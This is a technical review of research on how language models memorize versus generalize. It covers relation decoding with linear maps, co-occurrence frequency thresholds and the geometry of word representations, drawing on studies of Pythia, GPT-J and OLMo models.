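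A model may reproduce a training passage exactly without having stored it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a common test, which counts a sequence as memorized if the model is given 32 tokens from the training text and produces the next 32 exactly. Some sequences pass because they follow a template, such as a list of rising numbers, which a model could continue correctly without ever having seen it. Prashanth and colleagues call this reconstruction. They reserve recitation for sequences with at least six copies in the training text, and call the rest recollection.

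Recitation made up most of the sequences that the Pythia models memorized. But recollection's share grew from 4.5% in the model with 70 million parameters to 11.3% in the one with 12 billion, so larger models also reproduce more text that appeared rarely in their training data. Much of the recollected prose is legal or religious text that resembles many other passages. Its content may be common even though its exact wording is rare.

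### Three criteria that can disagree

The most familiar criterion for generalization is success on held-out inputs, which researchers have kept out of the training text. A model can't have stored the answers to these inputs, but it can still succeed by using a heuristic or copying the answer to a similar case. The criterion is also of little use for arbitrary facts, because nobody could work out the right answer without having read it.

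Another criterion compares the model's probabilities with counts in its training text. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, call the agreement between them distributional memorization. They first collected pairs of phrases with similar meanings, one from the question and one from the correct answer. In translation, for example, a pair is a phrase and its equivalent in the other language. They then counted how often the two appear in the same document of the Pile, and built what they call a task-gram language model from the counts:

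P(answer phrase | question phrase) = C(both phrases in one document) / C(question phrase)

Here C is a count over the whole corpus. Distributional memorization is the Spearman rank correlation between the logarithm of this estimate and the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to the answer phrase. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite, so a weaker correlation means more generalization.

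For Pythia models on TriviaQA, the correlation was above 0.35 with three-word phrases, and it rose with model size. On the knowledge questions in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, it was above 0.25 but fell as models grew. Neither GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nor translation showed a significant correlation, even though the models translated better from languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile. Larger models produced more phrase pairs that never appear together in any document.

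Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorization for factual questions and on generalization for translation and reasoning. A further test gives some support to the conclusion about factual questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions to resemble the training text more or less closely, and all five models they tried did better on TriviaQA with the more familiar wording, by 0.3 to 19 points. The conclusion about reasoning has weaker support, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems in the main experiment, and a model that can't do a task may have a low correlation simply because its probabilities are poor. Less familiar wording did help on GSM8K, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 points.

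The third criterion is how many of the model's internal components different inputs share. Researchers can extract a circuit for each input and measure the overlap, or disable a component and count how many answers change. This criterion comes closest to what "lookup" and "rule" mean, but the result depends on how finely one divides the model. For example, two questions can use the same MLP block but different neurons within it.

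A model that has learned every country's capital, and so acts as a perfect lookup table, can count as memorizing, generalizing or a mixture of the two, depending on the criterion. It can't name the capital of a country founded after its training, so by the held-out criterion it has memorized. It gives nearly 100% probability to Paris for France and to Funafuti for Tuvalu, although their counts in the corpus differ enormously. If the tiny remaining differences in probability are unrelated to the counts, the correlation is zero, which Wang and colleagues' definition treats as generalization. If the same attention heads extract the capital for every country but separate entries hold the cities, the machinery is only partly shared, so a criterion based on shared machinery would call it a mixture.

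### Two opposing hypotheses about frequency

Research on the English past tense offers one idea of how frequency affects whether a form is looked up or computed. Pinker and Ullman (2002), in *The past and future of the past tense*, defend the "words and rules" theory that speakers store irregular forms such as "went" in memory but can compute regular ones such as "walked" by adding an ending. English has about 180 irregular verbs, and they tend to be common. *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* links their frequency to how easily they are memorized, since children and adults make more mistakes on the rarer irregulars, which also tend to become regular over the centuries.

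Applied to language models, the argument has three premises: repetition makes an item easier to store, retrieving a stored answer blocks the general procedure, and the general procedure applies when no answer is stored. It follows that models look up frequent items and compute rare ones.

The opposing hypothesis, which could be called shared structure, also starts from repetition, but it holds that models handle frequent items with shared mechanisms and store rare ones separately. Frequent material changes the weights more often than rare material does. When many frequent cases follow one pattern, a single change to weights they all use reduces the error on all of them, so training tends to build shared mechanisms. These mechanisms don't help with a rare item that doesn't fit the pattern, so the model can only get it right by storing it separately. That may still be worthwhile. Kapatsinski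 (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, cites an argument by Vitaly Feldman that memorizing is especially important for accuracy in rare contexts.

The two hypotheses predict different results from experiments inside a model:

| Experiment | Words and rules | Shared structure |
|---|---|---|
| Disable components that many inputs use | Rare items fail, frequent ones survive | Frequent items fail, rare ones survive |
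| Disable components that serve a single item | Matters mostly for frequent items | Matters mostly for rare items |
| Compare the circuits for two items | More overlap if both are rare | More overlap if both are frequent |
| Alter an intermediate result, such as a digit sum | Answers to rare items change | Answers to frequent items change |

These predictions cover only the step that produces the answer. To answer any question, the model also needs components that read the prompt and write the output, and disabling those would make it fail on frequent and rare items alike.

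Each argument has a weak premise. The words-and-rules argument depends on a general procedure to fall back on. Past tenses and sums have one, but capitals and birthplaces don't, so for a rare fact the model would have to fall back on a heuristic or a guess. It is also doubtful that a stored answer would block a computed one in a transformer, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and both answers could contribute to the final logits. The weak point of the shared-structure argument is that repeating a single fact, even a million times, doesn't create a pattern across different facts.

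The hypotheses partly concern different frequencies. The words-and-rules hypothesis is about how often one item appears, while the shared-structure hypothesis requires many distinct cases, or a high type frequency. Both could be true of the same model. They conflict only if "frequent" means the same count in both, as it does when a researcher sorts items by count and compares the top group with the bottom one.

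### New contexts and word order

Kapatsinski varied both kinds of frequency in an experiment on GPT-2. The benchmark was a statistical method called hierarchical regression, which estimates a rate in one context by mixing what it has observed there with what it has observed in similar contexts:

estimate = w · (rate in this context) + (1 − w) · (rate in similar contexts)

w = (n / s²) / (n / s² + 1 / d²)

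Here n is the number of observations in the context, s² is the variance within it, and d² is the variance between contexts. If the two variances are equal, w is n / (n + 1), so the context's own data get half the weight after one observation and 90% after nine. This is a gradual version of words and rules, since the method never switches abruptly from general knowledge to memory.

Kapatsinski trained GPT-2 on strings of three invented words, in which the first two words affected the choice between two endings. One middle word followed ten different opening words and the other followed a hundred. After one pass through the data, GPT-2 treated all strings with the same middle word alike. By the twentieth pass, it had learned to distinguish the openings. In between, it relied more on the overall pattern for a middle word when the opening was rare, much as the regression did, and when the middle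 word followed a hundred openings rather than ten. The effect of rarity peaked around the eleventh pass and was no longer significant by the fortieth.

The effect of rarity fits the words-and-rules account, and the effect of distinct openings fits the shared-structure account's premise about type frequency. But the data consisted of 1,000 strings that GPT-2 saw dozens of times. Kapatsinski also compared only the outputs, so GPT-2 may reach similar estimates in an entirely different way.

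Natural text gave a different result. English speakers prefer "bread and butter" to "butter and bread" partly because they have heard it more often. They also have general preferences, such as putting short words first, and rely on them mostly for rare pairs, as the words-and-rules theory predicts. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested 594 word pairs on eight models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. They estimated how much each model's choice of order depended on the counts of each order in a large corpus of books and how much on the general preferences. The counts mattered in every model, especially for frequent pairs. The general preferences had no detectable effect in any model, even for rare pairs such as "alibis and excuses".

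This counts against the premise that models compute what they haven't stored, but only if the rare pairs were too rare for the models to have stored. A pair that a student has heard once may have appeared hundreds of times in a model's training text, and Houghton and colleagues didn't have counts from that text. They note that a model may have learned the general preferences but use them only for pairs it has never seen. Kapatsinski suggests that models may instead be unable to use some of the relevant features, such as word length, because they don't represent them.

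### A learning curve that pure memorizers reproduce

Another approach is to check which kind of knowledge appears first during training. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small through 450 checkpoints. They compared verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". The next word is likely to be a person after "gave it to the" and a place after "went to the". For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word predictions over many sentences, then measured how much these averages differed between any two verbs. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap.

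The two classes of verbs began to separate about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For two other classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both changes began at the same time. In a simple model that only counted which words occurred near each verb, differences between individual verbs came first. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstractions before it learns how individual words are used.

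Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that this order can arise without any abstraction. They simulated learners that keep a separate record for each verb and never share information between verbs. After n observations of a verb, the learner's estimate for word t is

P(t) = (count of t + k) / (n + k · V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary (1,000 words in the simulations) and k sets how cautious the learner is. It starts out as if it had already seen every word k times. With k = 0.01, a single observation raises a word's estimated probability from 0.1% to about 9%. With k = 1, the same observation only raises it to 0.2%.

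Changing only how cautious the learner was changed the order of learning. With k at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs. With k = 1, differences between verb classes appeared first in 70% of runs, and differences between individual verbs appeared first in 17%. In an idealized learner without random variation, class differences appeared first in 85% of runs.

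The researchers detect class separation before individual differences partly because they test for the two in different ways. They use a rank test for class separation, which can succeed while all the differences are tiny, as long as verbs are consistently closer to their own class. They count individual differences only once the average divergence within a class passes a fixed threshold. A cautious learner keeps all divergences small for a long time, so it passes the rank test first.

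Houghton and Kapatsinski's result shows that the order of the two onsets can't rule out that GPT-2 is such a memorizer, though they don't claim that it is one. Jian and Manning also found that, early in training, the probability of a typical noun, such as "airport" after motion verbs, rose and fell together across the verbs of a class. The two onset criteria don't cover this finding, but it is also evidence about outputs.

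### Derived words in GPT-J

A rule and a comparison with stored examples give the same answers when a pattern has almost no exceptions. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a pattern that varies, the use of "-ity" or "-ness" to turn English adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in "-able" mostly take "-ity" and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", but those ending in "-ive" or "-ous" can take either.

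They invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings, checked that none appeared in the Pile, and recorded which noun GPT-J preferred. They then compared its choices with those of two much simpler programs trained on adjectives and nouns from the same corpus. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the rule program merges similar word pairs into increasingly general rules and applies the most reliable one that fits, while the analogy program stores every word and chooses the ending whose stored examples are most similar, in total, to the new adjective. Each program had two versions, one that counted every distinct word once and one that counted every occurrence.

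For "-able" and "-ish", all four versions matched GPT-J equally well. For the variable endings, the analogy program that counted occurrences did best, matching 68.8% of GPT-J's choices for "-ive" and 70.3% for "-ous". The better rule program for each ending matched 66.2% and 65.7%. The difference for "-ive" wasn't significant. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule programs chose "-ity", which most adjectives in "-lative" take. But "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26, and both GPT-J and the analogy program that counted occurrences chose "-ness".

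Hofmann and colleagues also looked at real words, because GPT-J might use rules for regular adjective endings and analogy for the rest. They took adjectives for which the Pile contains only the "-ity" noun or only the "-ness" noun, and measured how much more probable GPT-J found that noun than the alternative. They argue that if a rule produced the noun, its frequency shouldn't matter. But for all ten adjective endings they tested, including the most regular, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that appeared over 100 times than about nouns that appeared ten times or fewer. The effect was largest for the endings where "-ity" and "-ness" competed most.

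They conclude that GPT-J doesn't use a rule for any of the endings. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that GPT-J has stored something about individual words even where the pattern is regular. If a rule and a stored form both add to the logits, confidence will rise with frequency even though the model also uses the rule, and the rise will look smaller where the rule alone makes the model nearly certain. The frequent and rare nouns may also differ in length and in how the tokenizer splits them.

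The result fits neither hypothesis well. Under the words-and-rules hypothesis, there is no need to store regular forms, especially rare ones, yet GPT-J's confidence in them depended on their frequency. The result also weakens the premise that type frequency drives generalization. People asked about the invented adjectives agreed best with the analogy program that counted each distinct word once, while GPT-J followed the number of occurrences. GPT-4 did too, and it agreed with people even less often on the variable endings. Both models are old, and the finding may not hold for current ones.

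### Compression beyond a perfect grammar

Nobody knows how well a model could predict a sentence of natural text from general knowledge alone, so there is no clear point at which memorization must begin. An artificial language can provide one. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) built a language of 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or end.

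They measured how many bits a model needs to encode a sentence x, which is −log₂ p(x). A model that knows nothing gives all 60 words the same probability at each of six positions:

6 · log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences appeared in training, chooses between two positions for U and among ten words for each category:

log₂(2 · 10⁶) = 20.93 bits

Perfect knowledge of the grammar saves 14.51 bits. If a model saves more than that on sentences from its training text, it must have stored some information about those particular sentences.

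Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained three small transformers on half of the possible sentences and tested them on familiar and held-out ones. Early in training, all three models' number of bits fell towards 20.93 for both kinds of sentence together. The smallest model stayed near that value, but the two larger ones later went below it on familiar sentences and got worse on held-out ones. By the end, the largest model gave almost every familiar sentence a higher probability than almost every held-out one.

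The training text contained a million of the two million grammatical sentences, so even a model that had memorized all of them and nothing else would need log₂(10⁶) = 19.93 bits per training sentence. Memorization can therefore lower the average on training sentences by at most one bit. The number of bits needed for held-out sentences has no upper limit, so the effect of memorization appears mostly there.

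This is better evidence that generalization came first than the order of onsets in GPT-2. The models predicted the held-out sentences as well as the familiar ones, even though the held-out sentences contained word combinations that no record of whole sentences could include. But every five-word core appeared equally often in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model treats frequent and rare items differently. The models also went through the data 128 times, much more often than large models usually train on a typical web page. And the baseline requires a known grammar, which English doesn't have.

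### What behaviour alone leaves open

If a model does better on frequent items, it may be using stored answers, or it may be applying a rule and gaining some confidence from stored answers. If frequency makes no difference, the model may have a rule, a complete table of answers, or a heuristic that works equally well for famous and obscure names. Success on held-out inputs rules out a table of whole inputs, but the model could still be using a table of parts, such as single-digit sums, or comparing the input with similar stored cases.

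Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that the distinction between memorizing and generalizing is always well defined. What a model has learned about "give" includes patterns that "give" shares with "sell", and the same weights may store both the shared patterns and what is specific to "give". That is a good reason not to expect models to store words and rules separately. But one can still test how separate they are by disabling the weights that a model uses for "give" and measuring how much its predictions for "sell" and "go" change. The answer will be a matter of degree, and observing the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs isn't enough to find it.

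A model may learn its preferred order for each pair of words from that pair's own history in the training data and still represent all these preferences in a common format. Models' outputs suggest that they learn each pair separately, but internal evidence suggests a shared format. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read the strength of a pair's preferred order from the model's middle and later layers, and that shifting the internal state along the probe's direction changes which order the model prefers.

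## Frequent relations and linear maps from subject to answer

In the standard account of factual recall, a transformer's later layers extract the answer from the vector at the subject's last token. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one simple formula could replace those later layers for all the subjects of a relation. If it can, the model treats those subjects alike in at least one step. The linear maps that Merullo and colleagues fitted for stars and other subjects are such formulas.

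### Fitting and testing the map

Let s be the subject's vector at some middle layer, c the rest of the prompt, and o the last-layer vector from which the model reads its next token. The layers in between compute o = F(s, c). This function is far from linear overall, but close to any one subject s₀ a linear approximation should hold:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

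W is the Jacobian of F at s₀, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The W and b computed for France may not work for Japan, so Hernandez and colleagues computed both for eight subjects, each time with the other seven as solved examples in the prompt, and averaged the results. The averaged W and b make up the relation's linear relational embedding (LRE).

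The averaged W gets the direction of change roughly right but underestimates its size, by a factor of between 2.5 and 4.3 in the four relations for which they report it. They correct this with a scaling factor β, which they fix once per model (2.25 for GPT-J):

LRE(s) = βWs + b

They score the formula in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model have the same top token. Causality measures whether the formula can be used in reverse to control the model. To make the model give Cat Stevens's instrument (guitar) for Miles Davis, they take the output vector o for Davis and o′ for Stevens, and calculate a change to Davis's subject vector:

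Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the directions in which W has a strong effect, because a full inverse would magnify the weakest and noisiest ones. They add Δs to the subject's vector, let the later layers run as usual, and count the edit as a success if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

A toy model shows the arithmetic. Suppose the relation is "landmark in country", subject vectors have two numbers, and the model computes F(s₁, s₂) = (s₁², s₂ + 1), where the first output is the score for France and the second the score for Italy. Fitting the map on two landmarks, with β = 1, gives:

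| Landmark | s | F(s) | W (by rows) | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (3, 0) | (9, 1): France | (6, 0), (0, 1) | (−9, 1) |
| Colosseum | (1, 2) | (1, 3): Italy | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Average | | | (4, 0), (0, 1) | (−5, 1) |

The map is therefore (4s₁ − 5, s₂ + 1). If the Louvre is at (2, 1), the map gives (3, 2) and the model gives (4, 2). France scores higher in both, so the map is faithful here. To change the model's answer for the Louvre to Italy, we use the Colosseum's output as the target. Then o′ − o = (1, 3) − (4, 2) = (−3, 1), so Δs = (−0.75, 1). The edited vector is (1.25, 2), for which the model computes (1.56, 3), and Italy scores higher. The map fails for a landmark at (1.7, 1.7), where the model's scores are (2.89, 2.7) and the map's are (1.8, 2.7), so the model answers France and the map gives Italy.

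Hernandez and colleagues tried this on 47 relations, using only facts the model answered correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. The map for capitals had a faithfulness of about 84% and a causality of 94%. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried reached more than 6% faithfulness, even though GPT-J named dozens of the CEOs correctly. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

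### Frequency thresholds

Merullo and colleagues fitted LREs for 25 factual relations from the same dataset. They used eight checkpoints each of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, trained on between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, and counted how often each subject and answer had appeared in the same training sequence by each checkpoint. For GPT-J, they had only the final model and document counts from the Pile. They relied mainly on causality because faithfulness can be high when a model gives the same answer to every prompt, as early checkpoints often do. Their usual causality score is more lenient than the original because it doesn't require the new answer to become the top prediction.

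Causality correlated more strongly with a relation's average subject-answer co-occurrence count (r = 0.82) than with counts of the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations with more than about 1,100 co-occurrences in GPT-J, 2,000 in OLMo-7B and 4,400 in OLMo-1B. It made little difference when in training a relation reached this threshold. Relations that were frequent enough already had good maps after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, so long training alone doesn't explain these maps. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish that.

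Accuracy was usually higher when linearity was higher, with a correlation of 0.74 between causality and five-shot accuracy in OLMo-7B. Sometimes the linear map formed before the model became accurate. For foods and their countries of origin, causality reached 65% while accuracy was 42%, and accuracy caught up later in training.

The link with co-occurrence looks weaker in a newer model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) compared counts with the faithfulness of linear maps for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence counts, 0.57 with counts of the answer alone and 0.14 with counts of the subject alone. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the newer one measured faithfulness at a single checkpoint, counted whole documents, and included associations such as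 the religion a first name suggests. But the stronger correlation with answer counts makes it less certain that co-occurrence is the count that matters.

### The constellations of stars

Stars and their constellations co-occur about 21 times on average, only a hundredth of OLMo-7B's threshold, so the low causality of 44% fits the general pattern, but the accuracy of 84% is surprising. Older models also did well, and GPT-J got about 276 of the 362 stars right with eight examples in the prompt. In Merullo and colleagues' data, only one other relation, products and their makers, had an accuracy far above its causality, and it was also rare.

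A correct answer therefore doesn't require a good linear map. Guessing a common constellation can't explain the accuracy either, because the dataset has about 30 different constellations.

One possibility is that the model stored each star's constellation separately and looks it up, with a different mapping from vector to answer for each star. An average of eight Jacobians would then describe none of these mappings well, even though each mapping works.

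Another possibility is that the name itself indicates the answer. Some stars in the dataset have catalogue names like "rho01 Cnc", where "Cnc" is the astronomers' abbreviation for Cancer. A model that knows the abbreviations can identify the constellation of any star with such a name, even one it has never read about. This would be a rule rather than a heuristic, because the abbreviation determines the constellation. Product names often contain the company's name, which might explain the other exception. The count of 21 may also be too low for some stars, because texts use other names for them. Astronomers also call rho01 Cnc "55 Cancri", which a search for the catalogue name would miss.

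The test's limitations may also explain the low scores. An LRE uses only the vector at the subject's last token, and the causality test changes only that vector. Through attention, later layers can still get the original name from other positions and earlier layers, and Hernandez and colleagues warn that such leakage can make an edit fail. Star names often span several tokens, so a model might gather the answer from more than one position. Both scores would then be low even if the model handled all the stars the same way.

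Rohweder and colleagues found the star relation hard to read in OLMo-3-7B as well, with a faithfulness of 47%. They also prompted the model with only a star's name followed by "is known for" and looked at its top associations. For rho01 Cnc, these included "machining" and "manufacturing", apparently because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. Solved examples about other stars would remove this ambiguity, so the model may use the examples in a five-shot prompt partly to recognize what kind of name it has been given.

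An invented star called "rho99 Cnc" would help to decide between these explanations, because a model could infer its constellation from the abbreviation "Cnc" but couldn't have a stored entry for it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked about invented stars, but with names such as "Bolo-03459" that contain no such clue. One model placed that star in Scorpius.

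The star relation isn't an exception on their measure of linearity. They fitted a map by regression and measured how much closer it brought the subject's vector to the direction of the answer's vector. The star relation scored 0.92, almost as high as landmarks and countries at 0.94, while companies and their chief executives scored 0.62. A map can score well by moving the subject's vector towards constellations in general, without picking out the right one. The 44% therefore comes from one test of linearity, and other tests of the same relation can give different results.

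### Estimating counts from the model

If linearity depends on frequency, we should be able to estimate frequency from linearity. This would be useful for models with open weights but secret training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to predict frequency counts for relations it hadn't seen. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer, while another also used the LRE scores.

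With the LRE scores, about 70% of the estimates of how often an answer appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count, roughly 30 percentage points more than without them. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the estimates were off by a factor of about 8 with the scores and 67 without. Estimates of co-occurrence counts were hardly better than always predicting the average.

They also fitted the program on one model and tested it on the other, as one would have to do with secret training text. The table shows the share of estimates within a factor of ten:

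| Count to estimate | Fitted on | Tested on | With LRE scores | Without | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Answer alone | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and answer together | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and answer together | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The high percentages for co-occurrence are misleading. Most of these counts lie close to their average, so always predicting the average is right more than half the time.

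Individual estimates varied widely in accuracy. For "Australia", with a landmark as the subject, the program estimated 2,986,989 occurrences in GPT-J's training text, about a sixth below the true count. For "Boötes", with the star Arcturus as the subject, it estimated 974,550, about 346 times too many. For "Princess Diana", which occurred 27,094 times, it estimated 5,826 when the subward was Prince William but only 131 when the subject was Prince Harry. The estimates seem to reflect how well the model handles a particular subject, which is only loosely related to how common the answer is. Linearity can suggest whether an answer is common or rare in a secret corpus, but it can't reliably show how often a particular fact appeared there.

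### What the map leaves to be stored

An LRE that works for subjects it wasn't fitted on shows that the model gets from subject to answer in much the same way for many of them. This gives some support to the idea that frequent relations are rule-like, though not to the other idea these results suggest, that rare ones depend on lookup. But the shared step only retrieves the capital, which the model still has to store for each country. The map works for France because earlier layers have already put the stored information about Paris into the vector for France.

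Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, separated storage from retrieval in a small transformer trained on artificial facts. Each subject's vector came to hold all of its attributes, and a simple linear map for each relation could read out the right one. The researchers then replaced all the facts with random new ones, wrote these into the subject vectors, and left the MLP block unchanged. Without any retraining, the network answered many questions about the new facts correctly. The MLP had learned a general way to select an attribute, and the vectors held the facts. Such a network stores each answer separately but retrieves them all with a shared mechanism, so neither "rule" nor "lookup" describes the whole process.

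Even the shared part may be less specific to the relation than the name suggests. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B named both cities correctly. The LRE for capitals reproduced the model's answer for 12 of them. When they kept its constant b but replaced βWs with the same term from the LRE for largest cities, it still named 12 capitals. The constant alone named none. In this case the constant seems to determine which relation the model is answering, while the matrix passes on more general information about the country.

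Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, reached a similar view from the 47 original relations and others they added. They applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others, mostly in GPT-J. Some maps gave the right answer more than 70% of the time for a relation they weren't made for. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a degree or a character trait overlapped, as did those for the country of a capital and the country of a dish. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, because "largest" starts like "large". Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country connected with something. Such a map is more general but cruder than a rule for capitals.

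Another result suggests that linearity depends largely on the subjects. Rohweder and colleagues built a readout from the "is known for" prompt, without using any relation, and checked how highly it ranked the answer the model later gave to each relation's questions. Across the 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B, and between 0.43 (GPT-J) and 0.69 in six other models. Their explanation is that a relation looks linear if the answer is already prominent in what the model associates with the subject. If so, frequency may produce good maps by strengthening the stored association between France and Paris rather than by teaching the model a better way to retrieve capitals. The readout correlated more strongly with faithfulness than any of their frequency counts did, but they didn't test whether frequency affects faithfulness through what the readout measures.

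A shared map can also produce an answer when there is nothing to retrieve. Lu and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The more linear a relation was by their measure, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. They argue that the shared structure makes it easy to produce a plausible country or constellation for any name. This is only a correlation over 15 relations, but it suggests that a mechanism that can produce answers for unseen inputs doesn't necessarily produce true ones.

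The evidence on frequency is also limited because both causality and the threshold counts are averages over whole relations, which mix famous subjects with obscure ones. A few very common pairs might account for a relation's average of 2,000 co-occurrences. The averages can't show whether the map works better for these pairs than for the rest, so they can't establish that a model handles frequent facts differently from rare ones.

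Within the capitals relation, the LRE was right for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which are rarer in text. It gave Paris as the capital of both Morocco and Ivory Coast. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few countries, chance alone would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time. The full model again did better than the linear approximation and got all 22 capitals right, including the ten that the LRE got wrong.

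The 0.82 correlation also can't separate the effect of frequency from those of topic and other things that vary with frequency, and retraining on altered text to separate them would take a lot of compute. Changing a trained model's weights takes less compute and can help show what different facts depend on. Researchers have tried this on the same relations.

### Why training favours linear structure

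There are theoretical reasons to expect some linear structure in any model trained to predict the next token. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) assume that a few yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or male, determine each word. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves open whether the next word is "king" or "queen".

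If f(d) is the model's vector for a context d and g(y) is its output vector for a word y, then the definition of the model's probabilities gives

log [P(king | d) / P(queen | d)] = f(d) · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of the male word against the female word are the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same product with every such f(d), so they must be equal except for any part whose product with every such f(d) is zero. Gender is then a single direction in the model's vector space. Merullo and colleagues see the equal odds as a condition on frequencies, since the odds come from how often each word appears in each context.

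Real text rarely meets this strict condition, because kings outnumber queens by a different ratio than men outnumber women. Jiang and colleagues therefore offer a second argument, based on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. When a context rules a word out, training keeps pushing that word's probability towards zero. They prove that, in a simplified version of the task, this eventually makes all the difference vectors for a concept point the same way. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen probabilities, the average similarity between these directions was above 0.97, where 1 means identical. In LLaMA-2, corresponding directions matched only partially.

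The theory explains why linear structure should appear, but not why it should take a thousand or more co-occurrences. It also concerns single concepts, while an LRE has to distinguish dozens or hundreds of answers.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the arrangement of word vectors directly from co-occurrence. Their proofs apply to simple word-embedding models, which learn one fixed vector for each word from how often it appears near other words. These models represent the strongest patterns in a table M with an entry for each pair of words:

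M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. The entry is zero if the words appear together only as often as they would by chance.

For the months of the year, the entry depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are. April goes with May about as strongly as October goes with November. The strongest patterns in a table with this property are sine and cosine waves, and the slowest wave completes one cycle per year. The two main coordinates of month m are therefore proportional to

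(cos(2πm / 12), sin(2πm / 12))

which puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues found this circle both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model. They also found that historical years lie along a curve and that US states are arranged roughly as on a map, as their theory predicts.

M measures association, with raw frequency divided out. If two words appear together twice as often as expected by chance, their entry is the same whether the words are common or rare. Frequent pairs therefore have no special geometry in this theory. Raw counts could still matter because a model needs enough examples to learn an association accurately, which may be one reason Merullo and colleagues found thresholds.

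*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) extends the idea to how vectors change from layer to layer in real language models. It reports that attention, averaged over a whole corpus, closely follows co-occurrence statistics, and argues that this partly explains why co-occurrence seems to affect the vectors' geometry so strongly.

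In the experiment most relevant to facts, Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months' word vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Each month's links to the many seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", are enough to place it in the year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was sufficient, but number words, which have no season, didn't work.

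Something similar may be true of France and Paris. Both appear with thousands of other words, many of them shared, and a model could learn part of the connection from those. This would fit Nadkarni and colleagues' finding that OLMo models could still learn many facts after researchers replaced the documents that mentioned both entities. It would also mean that the co-occurrence count in Merullo and colleagues' thresholds partly reflects how much training text there is about both entities in general.

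## Rare facts and the weights that few inputs share

If a model stores a rare fact separately, the weights that hold it should matter to few other inputs. Researchers can look for such weights without knowing which facts they hold. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked parts of the weights of OLMo-2 7B by how much they matter across a sample of text. They then removed the lowest-ranked parts and tested what the model could still do. Merullo also led the earlier study of linear maps and frequency thresholds, and both studies test relations from the same dataset.

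### Curvature for one example and for many

Loss curvature is how sharply a model's error, or loss, rises when its weights move in a given direction. Once training has levelled off, moving the weights a small distance d in one direction raises the loss by about

½ · c · d²

where c is the curvature in that direction.

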